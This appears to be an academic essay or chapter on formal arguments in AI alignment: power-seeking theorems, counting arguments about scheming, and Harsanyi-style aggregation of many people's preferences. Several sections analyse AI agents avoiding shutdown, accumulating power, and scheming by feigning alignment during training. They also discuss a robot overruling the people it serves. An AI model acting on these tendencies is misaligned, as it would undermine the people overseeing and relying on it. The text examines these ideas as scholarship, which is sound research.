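A sample of reasoning from Tak and colleagues' experiments shows how little a single coherent choice can reveal. Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It wrote that as an AI it has no personal preferences and can't receive money, and it tried to guess which answer the user expected. It decided to reply "Indifferent", but then answered $30.

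## From symmetry over possible goals to power-seeking

Researchers can't ask an AI system what it prefers before anyone has built it. Some therefore treat its goals as unknown and consider what it would do under most of the goals it could have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

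In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a formal version of part of the idea. They take any goal, shuffle its rewards among the states of the world in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting goals favour keeping options open.

### Shuffling the rewards

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a reward, which the agent receives on every visit. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, which is less than 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields a higher total discounted reward.

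In the main example, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down, and it can't reverse this choice. In the right room it can stay in either of two states, while in the left room it can stay in only one and can visit the other at most every second step.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 for each step in either of those two states in the left room, and 0 for everything else. Going left is then optimal. If we swap the reward of each state in the left room with that of its counterpart on the right, going right becomes optimal. Such a reassignment is a permutation, and a reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions we can reach by permuting it.

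The proof pairs each member of an orbit that favours the left room with its own partner that favours the right. Anything the agent can do in the left room, it can also do, state for state, in the right one. So if a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rooms' rewards makes right strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so no two share a partner. Some orbits also contain members that favour right and have no such partner, because the right room offers a second place to settle. "Most" therefore means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left, which could be only half.

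The same reasoning works against shutdown, because shutdown leaves the agent only one option and either room contains a copy of it. Turner and colleagues extend this to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. When several resting states are available, such agents tend not to end up in any particular one. Shutting down would leave an agent in one resting state and unable to reach the others, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding a nearby ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

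To connect this with power, they define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most the agent can earn starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average covers a range of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in the right room where the agent can settle has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Its counterpart on the left has about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

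In some environments, the option that gives an agent less power is better for most goals. In another of their examples, one route lets the agent reach three final states, and a second leads more directly to two of the same three. The first has power 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the second is better whenever the best final state is one of its two, which happens two thirds of the time. Turner had warned in an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, that one result linking power to what agents do was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. This example shows that the route with more power can differ from the one an optimal agent takes.

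### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as a utility function or the rewards developers use in training, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another.

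Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and we assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Of the six possible assignments, two give death the 10 and four give it to a fruit. We can turn each assignment that leads to death into one that leads to survival in two ways, by swapping death's utility with that of either fruit. Turner and Tadepalli prove in general that if there are n such redirections, and they never produce the same result twice, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit lead to the larger set of outcomes as to the smaller one. An agent that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random also survives two thirds of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always walks into the ghost, because that agent isn't retargetable.

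Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent explores a temple and collects objects. Suppose the agent's reward depends on what it holds at the end, and it can find a key in the first room or a sword further on. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values will make it leave. But if its learning algorithm is too weak to find a way out of the room, the agent will stay there whatever the rewards are. They therefore speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and so will produce power-seeking agents for more of their settings.

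However, we can also use the game to build a mirror image of the argument. The agent starts with five possible actions. Suppose climbing down a ladder is safe and the other four kill it. If the settings attach values directly to actions, at least four times as many of them lead to a fatal action as to the safe one. If they attach values to final outcomes, most lead the agent down the ladder, because it can reach many more outcomes if it survives. Turner and Tadepalli discuss both kinds of retargetability and consider the second more useful in practice. This is a good reason to count outcomes instead of actions, since people want AI systems that get results. But this reason is a claim about what people will build, and the argument fails the mirror test without it.

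### Four states or twelve

Even if we agree to count outcomes, we still have to decide what a single outcome is. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states and cares only about which one. It is shut down in one state and running in the other three. We can assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, or a quarter.

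Now suppose that when the machine shuts down, its display freezes on a digit from 1 to 9, and the agent can choose the digit. There are nine shutdown states and three running ones. If we shuffle twelve different rewards among them, the highest lands on a shutdown state in 9 cases out of 12, so by the same theorem, shutting down is now optimal for most assignments of the rewards.

| How we treat shutdown | Exchangeable rewards | Share in which shutdown is best |
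|---|---|---|
| One state | 1 for shutdown, 3 for running | 1/4 |
| Nine states, each with its own reward | 9 for shutdown, 3 for running | 3/4 |
| Nine states that always share a reward | 1 for shutdown, 3 for running | 1/4 |

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this objection with an example called Dreamland. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and lets the agent move freely among them but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then people could deal with the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland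 are much alike and value them similarly, but then the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of whether an agent will avoid it.

The second answer is more plausible, and it corresponds to the last row of the table. Few goals would depend on which digit a dead machine displays, but a running system can bring about a huge variety of results that people and organisations care about. Defenders of the original count can therefore say that it was closer to the truth. They may well be right, but they are now relying on a view about which differences an AI's goals will respond to. The same question arose for utilities over whole histories, where a robot could care about its exact sequence of twitches.

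The symmetry can also be read in the two ways we distinguished for other invariance axioms. Renaming the states leaves the agent unchanged, but swapping the reward for being switched off with the reward for running a hospital gives us an agent that wants something else. The theorem counts agents with different goals, but it doesn't show that they are equally likely to exist.

### The principle of indifference

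Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They still hold that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where the theorem applies. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

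The step from equal counts to equal probabilities uses the principle of indifference, under which you should consider two possibilities equally likely if you have no more reason to expect one than the other. This works well for a die, whose six faces are obviously symmetric, but it can give several answers when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less depends on whether we treat lengths, areas or volumes as equally likely. If every edge length is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. A 1 cm cube has faces of 1 cm² and the largest cubes have faces of 4 cm², so if every face area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The volumes go up to 8 cm³, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8. Someone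 who knows nothing else about the factory has no more reason to spread her probabilities evenly over lengths than over areas or volumes.

She might reply that all three answers agree that a small cube is no more likely than a large one. If many ways of measuring the possibilities lead to the same conclusion, that agreement is evidence for it, since the conclusion doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice between them. But the strength of that evidence depends on which measures we tried. We could also describe a cube by the time a stone takes to fall the length of its edge, which grows with the square root of that length. If every such time is equally likely, the probability of a small cube is about 71%. We would learn more about the cube's likely size from the factory's order book than from any of these four measures.

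### Robustness across distributions

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most careful version of the robustness reply. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts the money-pump arguments for expecting this. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and its utilities come from a probability distribution about which he assumes only three things: shuffling the utilities among the outcomes leaves their probability unchanged, no region of possible utilities has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He calls an agent with such utilities a random agent, and requires his results to hold for every distribution that meets these conditions.

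In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does, and more. Suppose an agent can take an apple, or go to a table where it can choose between an apple and a pear. If its preferences are random and have no ties, then half the time it prefers the pear and goes to the table. The other half it prefers the apple, which it can get either way, so it decides whether to go to the table by a coin flip. It therefore chooses the position with more options 75% of the time. If a position expands what an agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, a random agent will almost certainly choose it. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

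These results answer part of the worry about the cube factory, because we no longer have to choose a single probability distribution over utilities. But we still have to choose the list of outcomes. If shutting down lets the agent pick one of nine digits and running lets it pick one of three results, Tarsney's theorem implies that a random agent is at least as likely to shut down as to keep running, under every distribution he allows. Considering many distributions therefore doesn't correct for a badly chosen list, and the argument still fails the redescription test unless someone defends the list.

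Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one | Expected utility of favouring one |
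|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing how often such agents are hard to please. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world like ours, where even the strongest parties face rivals and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet life. He expects it to predict more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or seeking power required very large sacrifices.

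### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gets weaker results from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that we expect her desires to be equally well satisfied in every possible world, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that expectation, and that learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes another. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two, even if one of them is to shut herself down.

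Gallow and Tarsney describe an agent's options differently. Tarsney suggests that an agent that stays alive could, with some idealization, bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, by doing nothing. Every outcome available to the agent if it dies is then also available if it survives. Gallow prefers descriptions that include what the agent chose, because the agent might care about it. Being alive and idle is then a different outcome from being dead, so an agent that survives can no longer bring about every outcome of dying.

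Gallow finds three biases, the first of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in how much she might value an act is proportional to √(Σ P(W)²), where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for one that makes four worlds equally likely. Acts with a wider spread are more often the best of several, and also more often the worst.

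The second bias is towards keeping her present desires. If she changes them, her later choices will serve the new desires and usually satisfy the old ones less well. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

The third bias is closest to Turner and colleagues' theorem. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes on successive days and may take only one. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first only one time in ten. So she tends to make choices that allow more choices later.

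But this bias can lead Sia to risk her life. Gallow imagines that she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are normally distributed and she sticks to her plans, she will probably play. Someone who expects AI systems to protect themselves can fairly object that a system with work to do wouldn't value a game in this way, but this objection replaces random desires with a specific kind of goal.

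Gallow also objects that if we define power as the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful, just as birthday candles are if you give up nothing to have them. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would take risks to gain power, which isn't trivial. He agrees that they don't show whether an agent would try to take power away from people. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all defer to whoever spoke first, each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

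### From possible goals to trained ones

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs much more than a tendency to find power useful. As with self-preservation, an agent's other goals can outweigh its desire for power. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. Someone who predicts that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI would want power enough to do so. Turner and colleagues prove a theorem about keeping options open, but they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Their definition of power-seeking also covers an agent that seeks a better position from which to help people.

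His most important objection is that a permuted goal may not be one the agent could easily have had. He imagines meeting an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him prefer robbery, but that doesn't mean he is honest only by luck. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the permutations favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, we can infer little about an AI's goals from the number of harmful things it could do if training reliably steers it away from them.

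Tarsney had already responded to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and says it is unclear whether aligning them will be hard. He tries to establish only what we should expect if we don't know an agent's goals. This doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because all of Tarsney's distributions share the symmetry that Thorstad rejects. But Thorstad's own evidence about training is limited. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, citing good moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but not that a more capable agent would act on it.

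Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a related argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report. It concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power. According to the argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well for strategic reasons. There would therefore be more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training would probably produce a schemer.

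Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training examples perfectly is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every new problem, but the network learned to add. So the number of functions with some property is a poor guide to which function training finds.

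Defenders of the argument can count settings of the network's internal parameters instead of functions. Many settings may produce the same simple function, which could explain why networks generalize. This is a better measure, but using it requires estimating how many settings produce schemers, and nobody knows how to do that for future systems. Defenders can also say that overfitting was a real problem until engineers learned to prevent it, and that nobody has a proven method for preventing scheming. This is a reason to look for schemers and study how they might arise, but it doesn't establish how likely they are. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* states the general form of such arguments with the condition "absent any strong reason", and the dispute is over whether training provides such a reason.

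The theorems about power fail the bridge test for the same reason. Turner and Tadepalli note that the reward in training changes how a network behaves, but the network needn't try to maximize it. So even a complete count of reward functions wouldn't be a count of the goals that trained systems have. Turner has since included both papers among the counting arguments he considers irrelevant, though he still worries about people deliberately turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects.

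Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to narrow the gap in 2023 by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. This removes many irrelevant goals, but their argument still needs an assumption about which of the remaining goals the agent will learn. Researchers could study this by training many systems with slightly different rewards and recording how often each one avoids shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They could then replace the equal weights in the theorem with measured frequencies, at least for the kind of system they trained.

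## From coherent group choice to a weighted sum of everyone's utilities

An AI system may have to serve many people who want different things, and its designers then need a rule for combining those people's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that seems to settle much of this question without any controversial ethics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms, and that the preferences of the group, or of whoever chooses on its behalf, satisfy them too. His other premise was Pareto indifference, which requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. By his aggregation theorem, the group's utility function W is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

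W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

Utilitarians hold that we should maximize the total of everyone's well-being, and Harsanyi took the theorem as support for their view. He called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial", according to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018). But many people reject utilitarianism because it ignores how well-being is distributed, so they have reason to ask how trivial assumptions could lead to it.

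### A proof for two people

Suppose the group consists of Alice and Bob. We can write each option as a pair of utilities, with Alice's first. If two options have the same pair, both people are indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the pair.

Suppose the group assigns 0 to (0, 0), 2 to (1, 0) and 3 to (0, 1). A fair coin toss between the last two options gives each person an expected utility of 1/2. Because the group satisfies the VNM axioms, it values the toss at the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. Now suppose a compromise gives each person a utility of 1/2 for certain. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the compromise and the toss, so the group must also value the compromise at 2.5, which equals 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2. The same reasoning extends to every other pair and gives W = 2U₁ + 3U₂.

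The weights could be negative if we assume only Pareto indifference. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, deliberately assumes no more than this. The group may then prefer the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent. To get positive weights, we can add Strong Pareto, which also requires the group to prefer an option if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Even then, the weights may not be unique. If Alice and Bob have identical utility functions, weights of 1 and 1 represent the group exactly as well as weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

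The premises don't make the weights equal. Harsanyi later proposed choosing everyone's utility scale to make them equal. In the example, we could multiply Bob's utilities by 3/2 and give both people a weight of 2. But this only changes the notation, and Mongin and Pivato point out that no assumption of the theorem justifies it. Equal weights mean something only if we can compare different people's utility scales, and to justify them we also need a premise about impartiality. Harsanyi's separate Impartial Observer Theorem has such a premise, in which an observer has an equal chance of becoming each member of society. Those equal chances come from the principle of indifference, which gave several answers in the cube factory example.

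### A robot with two masters

Writers on alignment have used the theorem as a guide to what an AI should maximize. One post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies it to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought more carefully. But the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Andrew Critch dropped this assumption in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which concerns an AI that acts for several parties with different beliefs.

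*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

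A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't follow it. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r and splitting it scores 20, so the robot will give her all of a red cake only if r is at least 2/3. By the same calculation, it will give Bob all of a green cake only if r is at most 1/3.

Critch and Russell show that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other, exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs before the robot observes anything. After the robot makes an observation, maximizing this sum amounts to multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot saw. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1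 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20.

The robot in effect settles a bet between Alice and Bob. If they share beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they don't, someone who makes bad predictions will lose influence over the robot, even when those predictions have nothing to do with what she wants from it. Critch and Russell assume that the two know each other's beliefs and still disagree, since otherwise each might learn something from the other's confidence.

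### Why differing beliefs break the theorem

The robot's behaviour illustrates a theorem that Philippe Mongin proved in 1995. He replaced the VNM framework with Savage's, in which people's preferences reveal their probabilities as well as their utilities. Suppose two people and their group all satisfy Savage's axioms, the group respects unanimous preferences, and the two people agree about at least one pair of options. Then if their utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical.

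In the cake example, the Pareto principle requires the group to weight Alice's utility against Bob's by 9 to 1 if the cake is red and by 1 to 9 if it is green. But Savage's axioms require a group to value outcomes the same way in every state of the world, so the ratio has to be the same for both colours. The group can meet both requirements only if Alice and Bob give each colour the same probability, if they want the same things, or if one of them gets zero weight. Critch and Russell's robot satisfies the Pareto principle by letting the value of feeding Alice depend on the colour of the cake.

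Others would give up the Pareto principle instead, because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the facts. If the chance of a red cake is really 1/2, each can expect 15 from the bet and 20 from splitting. Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity. An arbitrator who knew the real chance would have a good reason to overrule them both, though a robot that did so would put its own beliefs above those of the people it serves.

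In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to options that depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. This rules out the bet on the cake and lets the group combine utilities and probabilities separately, each as a weighted sum. However, Mongin and Pivato give an example in which people agree on every relevant probability and are still unanimously wrong. In an adapted version, a machine has a fault on the left (49% likely), in the middle (2%) or on the right (49%). The first repair works if the fault is on the left or right, and the second works only if it is in the middle. Alice discovers that the fault isn't on the right, and Bob that it isn't on the left. Each is now 96% sure that the first repair will work, but if they shared what they knew, they would see that the fault is in the middle and the first repair will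 fail. An AI that collected only their preferences and probabilities would choose the wrong repair.

### Diamond's coin toss

Even when everyone agrees about the probabilities, people may doubt that a group should satisfy independence, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal claims to a single ticket, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. We could give it to Alice, for a total utility of 1 + 0 = 1, or toss a fair coin for it, which gives each an expected utility of 1/2 and again a total of 1. The group is indifferent between Alice having the ticket and Bob having it, so by independence it must also be indifferent between giving it to Alice outright and tossing the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

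Harsanyi replied in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1974) that anyone choosing for a group should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, which he took to be Bayesian. Sen answered that this begs the question of what those standards are. He was right, because Diamond had disputed whether independence is one of them for a group.

Harsanyi also argued that Alice and Bob had taken part in a "great lottery of life" that determined who each of them would be. He thought that once we take that lottery into account, we no longer have any intuitive reason to prefer the coin toss. This reply does more than restate the axiom, but it asks Bob to accept a chance he had before he was Bob in place of one he could have now. Simon Grant and colleagues argued in 2010 that lotteries over who someone is need not obey the same axioms as lotteries over what happens to them.

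A defender of independence could instead redescribe the outcomes. Perhaps Bob is worse off if he never had a chance than if he lost a fair toss, and losing without a chance is worth −0.2 to him. Giving Alice the ticket outright then scores 0.8 and tossing the coin scores 1, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the toss higher. As when Maurice split his options, this preserves the axiom by making it less informative, because we have to decide which kinds of unfairness count as part of an outcome before we can apply it.

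We can also run the removal test on independence. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep the axioms for individuals and Strong Pareto but drop independence for the group. They assume instead that when the group is indifferent between two options, a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is exactly as good as one with the chances reversed. They also assume that if some people prefer one option and some the other, an even toss is better than either. These premises, with continuity, allow the group's utility function to include squares and products of individual utilities. One such function is

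W = U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂.

This gives 1 for giving Alice the ticket outright and 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25 for the toss. Without group independence, we can no longer derive a plain weighted sum. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that slightly weakening the Pareto premise has a much smaller effect, leaving the group's utility function close to a weighted sum.

### What the utilities measure

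Sen had another objection, which the economist John Weymark developed. Even if a group must maximize a weighted sum of VNM utilities, those utilities may not measure well-being. Suppose Alice's VNM utilities for $0, $500 and $1,000 are 0, 0.6 and 1. She then prefers $500 for certain, with a utility of 0.6, to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, with an expected utility of 0.5. This preference doesn't show that the first $500 would improve her life more than the second.

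But suppose her well-being is the cube of each number. It is then 0 with no money, 0.216 with $500 and 1 with $1,000, so the second $500 improves her life more than three times as much as the first. This is compatible with all of her choices, because cubing the expected utility of every lottery doesn't change how the lotteries rank. It would mean that she is very cautious about risking her well-being.

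The difference matters once we add people's utilities together. If Bob has the same utilities as Alice and the weights are equal, the two ways of measuring lead to opposite recommendations.

| | $500 each | $1,000 for one, nothing for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of VNM utilities | 1.2 | 1 |
| Sum of their cubes | 0.432 | 1 |

If the cubes measure well-being, Harsanyi's formula favours the equal division even though that division has less total well-being, so the formula isn't utilitarian in the original sense.

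Broome doubted that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, beyond which is better. If we don't, there is no separate measure of how much better things are for VNM utility to misrepresent. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still didn't think their answer was enough.

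The philosopher Hilary Greaves develops a similar answer in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She compares "well-being" with "big". If we are told that one cubic package is twice as big as another, we can't say whether it needs a doorway twice as wide until we know whether "twice as big" refers to edges, faces or volume. She tentatively concludes that early utilitarians' talk of well-being was indeterminate in the same way, so Harsanyi could legitimately make it precise by choosing the VNM scale. She accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

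Greaves also considers other scales, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or using whatever quantity in the brain turns out to determine happiness. If people had good reason to prefer one of these, Sen's objection would return. Greaves's answer also makes the conclusion less controversial, because someone who thinks that benefits to worse-off people matter more can accept the first row of the table as describing their own view. They still have to accept that the group's preference for an equal division depends on how cautious Alice and Bob are about their own money, which may surprise them whatever we call the numbers.

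Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, look for a way to connect the two scales without assuming that they match. They consider it question-begging to use an axiom that directly links VNM utilities to the strength of people's preferences. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up well-being, and assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying both the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. They prove that, under some technical conditions, her well-being numbers must then be VNM utilities.

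In our example, someone who adds up the cubes can't extend her ranking in this way. She prefers giving $1,000 to either Alice or Bob alone over giving them $500 each. A weighted sum of VNM utilities could match this only if a₁ and a₂ were both greater than 0.6(a₁ + a₂), which is impossible for positive weights. However, she can reject the Pareto premise. Alice and Bob would each rather have $500 for certain than a coin toss that gives both of them $1,000 or both nothing, but the toss has a higher average total of well-being by her measure. If she is sure of that measure, she has a reason to overrule them. Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument therefore persuades only those utilitarians who already think a group should respect unanimous preferences about risk.

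### Where indifference to distribution comes from

Neither the group's VNM axioms alone nor the Pareto principle alone makes the group indifferent to how benefits are distributed. The following rules show this for nonnegative utilities, where E is the expected value.

| Rule for the group | Satisfies the VNM axioms | Satisfies Pareto for lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize E(√U₁ + √U₂) | Yes | No |
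| Maximize √E(U₁) + √E(U₂) | No | Yes |
| Maximize E(U₁ + U₂) | Yes | Yes |

A group that follows the first rule cares about equality in the final outcome. Mongin and Pivato show how this can conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a utility of 81 and who gets 9, so each person expects 45. In another lottery, the coin decides who gets 64 and who gets 25, so each expects 44.5. Both people prefer the first lottery, but the group prefers the second, because it adds square roots and 8 + 5 is more than 9 + 3. A group that follows the second rule cares about equality in people's expectations, so it chooses Diamond's coin toss. To satisfy both premises, a group has to give up both kinds of concern for equality.

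So the indifference to distribution comes from combining the premises, which makes the theorem more informative than if one axiom stated the conclusion. A person sympathetic to equality may find it reasonable both to plan coherently for a group and to respect unanimous preferences. She then learns from the theorem that she can't do both and still favour an equal distribution of VNM utilities. If she keeps her view about equality, she has to give up one of the premises.

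The argument does worse in the opponent test when the opponent has already made that choice. Diamond rejects independence for groups because he values fair chances, and Harsanyi's appeal to rationality gives Diamond no other reason to accept it. Someone who cares about equal outcomes can reject the Pareto principle for lotteries in the same way. Using the theorem against either of them begs the question, although persuading each would take a different argument.

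Completeness matters less here than it did for shutdown. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which people and groups can leave some options unranked. Each person or group then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and under the Pareto principle the group's set still consists of combinations of the members' utilities. This result is less definite, but it gives little support to someone who rejects weighted sums altogether.

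*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the more radical objection that an AI serving many people doesn't need a group preference at all. It argues that reported preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, that maximizing an aggregate of them is computationally intractable, and that people may gain by misreporting what they want. Developers also tend to treat a judgment about one norm as an overall preference, even though a person who marks one answer as more polite may still think the other is better. The paper favors having many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected have agreed on for its role.

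They object to the assumption that there is a group ranking for the axioms to constrain, which Harsanyi's theorem does not justify. Agreed norms could settle many cases without a group ranking, such as whether an assistant may reveal a user's medical records. But those norms may not settle how a hospital's scheduling system should divide scarce appointments among patients who all have a claim to them. If the people who write the system's rules want it to rank every possible schedule, they must decide whether the ranking should satisfy both of Harsanyi's premises.

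## Choosing how to combine people's values by invariance to scale

Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much each person's utilities should count, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. One response is to require that the group's ranking stay the same when the scales change, but different kinds of change lead to different rules.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's scales each have an agreed zero, such as what that person would get if the two couldn't reach a deal. Option X gives Alice 10 and Bob 2, and option Y gives each of them 5. If we multiply Bob's scale by ten, X gives him 20 and Y gives him 50.

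| Rule | Original scales | Bob's scale multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | X, by 12 to 10 | Y, by 55 to 30 |
| Largest product | Y, by 25 to 20 | Y, by 250 to 200 |
| Largest minimum | Y, by 5 to 2 | X, by 10 to 5 |

Only the product keeps its ranking, because the change multiplies both products by ten. If Bob's unit is arbitrary, this looks like a good reason to use the product.

Other changes preserve the rankings of other rules. If we move Bob's zero so that each of his original numbers rises by 10, X becomes (10, 12) and Y becomes (5, 15). The sum still ranks X higher, but the product and the minimum switch from Y to X. Now suppose the numbers show only the order of people's situations, so we can replace any number as long as the order stays the same. In the original numbers, replacing 10 with 100 reverses the product's ranking, and replacing each 5 with 9 reverses the sum's.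 The minimum ranks Y higher in both cases.

### From invariance axioms to rules

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem applies when utilities are ordinal and we can't compare them between people. The group's ranking must then stay the same when we apply a different increasing function to each person's utilities. Arrow also requires the rule for combining utilities to give a complete and transitive ranking of at least three options whatever people's utilities are, to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it (weak Pareto), and to rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two (binary independence). Any rule that meets these conditions has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

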